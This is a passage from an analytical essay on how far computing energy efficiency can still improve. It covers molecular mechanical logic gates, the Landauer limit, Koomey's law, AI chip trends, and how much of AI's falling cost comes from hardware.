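At 100 MHz, a joint turns through about one radian in 10 nanoseconds and loses 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules. Merkle and colleagues estimate that a whole lock loses about ten times as much, which is 1/120,000 of the Landauer limit.

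### The claimed advantage of 10¹¹

*Molecular Mechanical Computing Systems*, a 2016 report by the same group, estimated a loss of about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per gate at 100 MHz and an efficiency of 10¹² GFLOPS (billion FLOPs a second) per watt. It described this as 10¹¹ times better than conventional computers, which implies that those computers achieved about 10 GFLOPS per watt.

The most efficient supercomputer in June 2026 was KAIROS, in Toulouse, at 73.28 GFLOPS per watt, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The claimed advantage over KAIROS is 1.4 × 10¹⁰, so a decade of progress in conventional machines has reduced the advantage from eleven orders of magnitude by less than one.

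The losses missing from the claim matter far more. An efficiency of 10¹² GFLOPS per watt is 10²¹ FLOPs per joule, or 1 zJ per FLOP. At the 2016 figure, that is enough energy for about 25,000 gate operations, a plausible number for the 64-bit arithmetic that the supercomputer ranking measures. But 1 zJ is only a third of the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, so the machine could erase at most one bit for every three FLOPs, even if its joints had no friction.

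The moving parts also have kinetic energy. To show that the forces would not break any bonds, Merkle and colleagues assume that half the mass of a lock, 9 × 10⁻²² kg, swings back and forth with a top speed of 6.28 metres a second. These numbers give a kinetic energy of 18 zJ, about 4 kT. To match the claimed loss, the drive would have to recover all but about two millionths of this energy in every cycle. Seet and colleagues describe the kinetic energy of earlier mechanical gates as much higher than kT. A complete gate contains several locks, but recovering the energy is a serious problem even at 4 kT.

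The table shows how each of these losses would affect the claim if one lock moved per gate operation. The cantilever figures are the ones Seet cites for atomic force microscopes.

| Assumption | Energy per FLOP | FLOPs per joule | Advantage over KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint friction only, as claimed in 2016 | 1 zJ | 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Also erases 64 bits per FLOP | 185 zJ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 70 million |
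| Recovers kinetic energy as well as the best cantilevers (0.01% lost per radian) | 280 zJ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 50 million |
| Recovers it as well as ordinary ones (0.1% lost per radian) | 2,800 zJ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 5 million |
| Recovers no kinetic energy | 900,000 zJ | 10¹⁵ | 15,000 |

The value for joint friction that Hogg and colleagues published in 2017 is also more than four times the one in the 2016 report. That increase alone would cut the claimed gain to about a quarter.

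Each joint also has a small energy barrier to rotation, of a fifth of kT. Climbing it takes about 350,000 times as much energy as friction dissipates in one movement, and the machine has to recover nearly all of that energy on the way down. Merkle and colleagues suggest mounting the joints at the two ends of a link 60 degrees out of step, so that one is at the top of its barrier when the other is at the bottom. In an ideal structure, the two barriers would cancel exactly.

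The energy figures exclude the clock that drives the system. Merkle and colleagues sketch ways to generate the clock signals but leave the full clocking system outside the paper's scope. They also acknowledge that a joint linked to other parts could have different drag from the simulated rotor, which turned freely in its housing.

Even the worst row in the table still shows a 15,000-fold advantage, so the design could be far better than CMOS if the energy lost in the clock, memory and wiring were comparably small. An advantage of 10¹⁰ for a whole computer looks out of reach. A range of 10⁶ to 10⁸ seems a more reasonable reading of the claim, but even that assumes someone can build a drive that returns energy at least as well as a microscope cantilever.

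The gates are also large by molecular standards. A lock measures about 27 × 32 × 7 nm, nearly 100 times the volume per interlock in Drexler's processor, and runs at a tenth of the speed. A lock would still take up only about a millionth of the silicon volume per transistor in an H100, so there would be room for the extra hardware that slow logic requires, though it is uncertain whether anyone could make it cheaply.

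### Simulated gates and their errors

Seet and two colleagues tried to avoid the kinetic energy problem by making the parts much lighter. In *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, the NAND gate is a pair of hinged wings that the two input bits push or pull into position. The simulation treats each part as a rigid cluster of beads, the largest of which has about the mass of a small molecule. Every part is subject to drag and to random kicks that match the temperature. Rotating dipoles outside the circuit drive the motion, the way a magnet turns a compass needle.

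The gates ran at 1.44 and 2.87 GHz, faster than Drexler's rods or Merkle's locks. Even at the higher speed, the kinetic energy of a gate and its drivers stayed within 0.3 kT of its thermal value. The work per cycle was roughly proportional to clock speed, so the loss approached zero at low speeds. In a separate test of erasure, the work converged on kT ln 2 as the mechanism slowed, and running it backwards recovered the same amount.

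These results support the idea that mechanical gates can compute almost reversibly in the presence of thermal noise. They are much weaker evidence about how much heat such gates would actually produce. The simulation models drag as that of air on a sphere, and its rigid parts cannot vibrate internally, so two of the losses that Drexler had to estimate are absent or only crudely represented. The work figures also leave out the energy needed to run the external drive, on the grounds that one drive could serve many circuits.

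Connecting gates was difficult. When one gate fed the next directly, 4.6% of results were wrong with two gates and 12.9% with three. Letting each gate settle before the next one moved reduced the errors, but a chain of n gates then needed n + 1 separate drives. The most complex circuit was a three-gate half adder, which adds two bits. With boosters to strengthen its signals, the half adder made no errors in 4,800 runs at 596 kelvin, twice room temperature.

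That is not nearly enough to show that a computer would work. Drexler's processor could tolerate a failure rate of only about 3 × 10⁻²³ per interlock cycle, and no simulation can test that directly. The high-temperature results can be roughly extrapolated to room temperature if errors follow the e^(−E/kT) rule for a single energy barrier. A gate that started from a neutral position failed up to 0.02% of the time at 1,788 kelvin, which implies a failure rate of about 10⁻²² at room temperature. But a gate switching between two definite inputs failed up to 0.05% of the time at 1,192 kelvin, which implies about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 60 errors a second in the processor. The second case is closer to real use, so the design probably needs stronger barriers or error correction.

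### Mechanical logic in the laboratory

Experimenters have measured a loss well below kT in a mechanical logic gate, though one far larger than any of these designs. *Sub k_B T micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate* (López-Suárez, 2015) describes the device, an OR gate made from a microscopic cantilever bent by electrostatic forces. Because an OR gate's output does not reveal its inputs, the paper presents the result as an irreversible gate working below the expected limit.

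*A discussion about LNG Experiment* (2017) disputes that reading and describes the same device as a reversible gate with three inputs and three outputs, which erases nothing and so agrees with Landauer's principle. This interpretation seems better because the inputs are still there when the gate returns to its starting position, which is also why Drexler's rods can go below the limit. The experiment supports the claim that a mechanical gate can be very efficient, but it doesn't show that such gates can drive one another or run quickly, both of which matter for a complete computer.

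There is even less evidence on molecular joints. Hogg and colleagues cite an experiment that measured the work needed to force one bond to rotate in a molecule attached to a surface. It took 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is about 12 kT and roughly 20 million times the frictional loss calculated for their joint at 100 MHz. The measurement is compatible with the calculation, because the molecule was crowded and had a high barrier to rotation, and a well-designed machine could recover much of the work. But it sets only an upper limit on the loss, which is far too high to test the calculation.

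Merkle and colleagues suggest that mechanical logic could be built without molecular links and joints, using existing methods for making microscopic machinery, if flexible strips replaced the joints. They calculate that with strips 2 micrometres wide, a die 2.8 cm on a side could hold the equivalent of 2,200 transistors, as many as Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971. An H100 has 80 billion transistors in about the same area.

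## How fast the remaining gain could be used up

Conventional chips would use up their remaining efficiency gain in the mid-2040s if they kept improving at the average rate since 2000, but the transistors that manufacturers plan to build can support that rate only until about 2035. Better chips account for only about a sixth of the recent fall in the cost of using AI, so the limit on chip efficiency matters less for AI than it may seem.

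### Koomey's law and its slowdown

Koomey's law is the observation that computations per joule double at regular intervals. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of information technology, published it with three colleagues in 2011. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* gives the original doubling time as 1.6 years since the beginning of the computer age. Koomey re-analysed the data and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000, a slowdown that fits the end of Dennard scaling. AMD's data for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the slower trend. Ho and colleagues use nearly the same figures, 1.5 years up to 2000 and 2.7 years since.

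Doubling every 1.5 years gives a hundredfold gain in ten years, while doubling every 2.7 years gives only a thirteenfold one.

Both figures are for computers running at full output. Laptops and desktops are idle most of the time, and their efficiency in typical use improved faster than their peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016, mainly because they used less power while idle. Lower idle power does little for AI accelerators, because operators try to keep them busy.

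Supercomputers did somewhat better for a while. In *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, Koomey reports that efficiency doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019. Supercomputers' efficiency in 64-bit arithmetic has since improved much more slowly. Frontier performed about 52 billion operations per joule in 2022 and KAIROS performed 73 billion in 2026, a rate at which doubling takes eight years. One likely reason is that chip makers now give more of each chip to the short number formats that AI uses.

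### Gains at fixed precision

The headline trend for AI chips is faster than Koomey's. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures conflict, since efficiency growing 40% a year doubles in 2.1 years, and doubling in 2.7 years requires only 29% a year. According to the same overview, NVIDIA's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which implies a doubling time of 2.5 years.

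How much of this came from using fewer bits? The gains from NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 to its Rubin chip of 2026, at rated power, imply very different doubling times in different formats:

| Comparison | Gain in operations per joule | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 on both | 1.2-fold | 13 years |
| FP8 on both | 2.7-fold | 2.8 years |
| FP16 on the H100, FP4 on Rubin | 11-fold | 1.2 years |

The FP8 row seems the fairest measure of progress at fixed precision, because both chips have circuits built for that format. Its doubling time of 2.8 years is almost the same as Koomey's since 2000. The FP16 row is probably too pessimistic, because it uses rated power. Still, 16-bit efficiency may have fallen recently. If the B200 draws about 1,000 W, it performs roughly 2.2 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, compared with Rubin's 1.7 × 10¹².

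Data on speed lead to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit operations per second on AI chips have grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Matrix units and shorter number formats added further gains, and Epoch AI credits them with about half of the overall improvement in performance since their introduction.

Chip makers can't keep gaining from shorter numbers for long. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. According to Epoch AI's overview, there is little or no room to shrink the formats further. Users can still benefit from formats that chips already support. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* suggests that FP8 could be the standard for training by around 2028. Four-bit training might follow, but keeping it stable remains difficult.

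### Years to each ceiling

The number of doublings in a gain is its base-2 logarithm. A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings, which take 21 years at 2.7 years each. A gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude is about 22 doublings, or 58 years. Each order of magnitude takes nine years at this rate, or just under seven if efficiency grows by 40% a year.

Each count of years has to start from the year the chip used in the comparison came out. Ho and colleagues measured their 200-fold gain relative to the H100, so the 21 years began in 2022.

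| Ceiling | Starting point | Gain | Reached at 2.7 years per doubling | Reached at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned transistors, lean circuits | Rubin, 2026 | 10–13 | 2035–2036 | 2033–2034 |
| CMOS at 100 kT per switch | Rubin, 2026 | 110–155 | 2044–2046 | 2040–2041 |
| CMOS, Ho and colleagues, 16-bit | H100, 2022 | 200 | 2043 | 2038 |
| CMOS, Ho and colleagues, 4-bit | Rubin, 2026 | 310–420 | 2048–2050 | 2043–2044 |
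| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 10¹³ per joule, 2025 | 3 million | 2083 | 2070 |

At the slower rate, a fivefold error in the ceiling moves the date by only about six years. Ho and colleagues' full range, from 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency, corresponds to dates from 2037 to 2049.

The bigger doubt is whether the rate will last. Doubling every 2.7 years until 2038 would require a 22-fold gain over Rubin. The planned transistors would give only a 10- to 13-fold gain, or a doubling every 3.2 to 3.6 years. At that slower pace, chips would reach the 100 kT ceiling between about 2048 and 2052, assuming someone finds a way to make the necessary transistors.

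Some forecasts put the slowdown earlier. In describing its model of graphics processors, Epoch AI cites the 2022 industry roadmap, in which the smallest printed dimensions stop shrinking around 2028. In the model's median forecasts, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033, although the model leaves out gains from stacking chips.

The dates for reaching the Landauer limit assume a constant rate of improvement and are not forecasts. CMOS can't reach the limit, so a new kind of logic would have to take over in the 2040s and keep improving at the same rate for decades. If each operation requires 100 to 1,000 erasures instead of 10, the dates at the slower rate come 9 to 18 years sooner.

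### Chips, software and production

Forethought compares chip technology with two other sources of AI progress, using a single measure called effective compute. If better software lets a developer train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises by one order of magnitude, as it would with ten times as many chips.

For chip technology, Forethought uses the CMOS ceiling and the Landauer limit, which give about 2 and about 6 orders of magnitude.

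The software estimate, about 12 orders of magnitude, starts from human learning. Forethought estimates that a person uses 10²⁴ FLOPs to learn over a lifetime. It assumed that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ FLOPs to train. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, training would have to become five orders of magnitude more efficient to match people. Training could become more efficient than human learning, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not optimise brains for learning alone. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders for such reasons, for a total of 9 to 15.

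The third source is making more chips and powering them. AI chips used roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought made its estimate, and that share could rise about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

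The three gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. The gains from software, CMOS and production on Earth total 19 orders of magnitude, including 2 from CMOS. With chips near the Landauer limit, the total is 23.

A rapid rise in AI capability could therefore continue after conventional chips reached their efficiency limit. If AI systems became good enough to improve their own software, they could in principle make far larger gains on existing hardware than the remaining improvements in CMOS efficiency would provide. Even a 200-fold gain in chip efficiency is modest compared with the recent growth in spending and scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 200-fold increase takes only 3.3 years.

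A shortage of energy would not stop very large training runs soon, either. Ho and colleagues calculate that the world's energy consumption in 2021 could power about 10³⁵ operations at their efficiency ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic, roughly ten billion times the number used to train GPT-4.

All of these estimates are uncertain. Forethought calls its essay a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The software range alone spans six orders of magnitude, three times as many as the whole gain expected from CMOS. Forethought set aside human constraints, and it notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

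### Whether AI can speed up chip development

There is some evidence that AI helps with parts of chip design. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning system could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Google has used the method on its TPUs, though other researchers have disputed how well it compares with existing tools. In 2025, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and the designers adopted the change.

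Neither example shows that a whole chip reaches customers sooner. NVIDIA has released a main generation every two years since 2020 (A100, H100, Blackwell and Rubin), and FP8 efficiency has improved no faster than Koomey's trend. AI may be helping engineers design more complicated chips in the same time, which would not show up in the release dates.

Faster design would have the most effect on circuit overhead. Removing that overhead would give a 3.5- to 4.7-fold gain, equal to five to six years of progress at the current rate. Most of the remaining gain requires new transistors, which engineers have to make and test in a factory. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 the physical side of scientific research will have advanced less than the digital side. The forecast is general, but chip manufacturing seems a clear case.

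If design takes half the time between generations and AI makes it instantaneous, the other half remains, so progress at most doubles in speed. A 200-fold gain would then take about ten years instead of 21.

Several of the remaining delays are long:

- **Factories.** TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Once a plant is running, an advanced wafer still takes roughly three months to pass through it.
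- **Equipment and memory.** One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Epoch AI's overview suggests that high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chips in late 2025.
- **Data centres.** Epoch AI puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale site at about two years.
- **Replacement.** Half of the leading chip designs since 2017 were still training frontier models 3.9 years after release, so a better chip takes time to raise the average.

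AI and robots might shorten some of these delays, particularly construction, but there is little evidence yet of how much.

### How much of AI's falling cost comes from chips

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop.

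Improvements in chips explain little of that. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. It measures performance in bit-operations (operations multiplied by the bits in each number), so switching to shorter formats doesn't inflate the figure. At that rate, performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.8 in 18 months, which leaves a factor of about 400 for everything else.

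Chips account for a factor of 1.49 in the 13-fold yearly fall, which leaves a factor of 8.7 from other sources. Measured in orders of magnitude, chips contributed about a sixth of the fall. Energy efficiency contributed even less, because electricity is only a small part of the cost of computing.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes it to competition and better algorithms as well as hardware. Estimates in the studies it cites range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and level of performance.

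Some of the fall comes from pricing, not technology. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, perhaps because the first company to reach it can briefly charge a premium. Companies may also be selling below cost. After two years the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year, which is probably a better guide to technical progress. Dividing that by the 1.49-fold a year from chips leaves about 3.2-fold a year from other sources, nearly three times the contribution of chips when measured in orders of magnitude.
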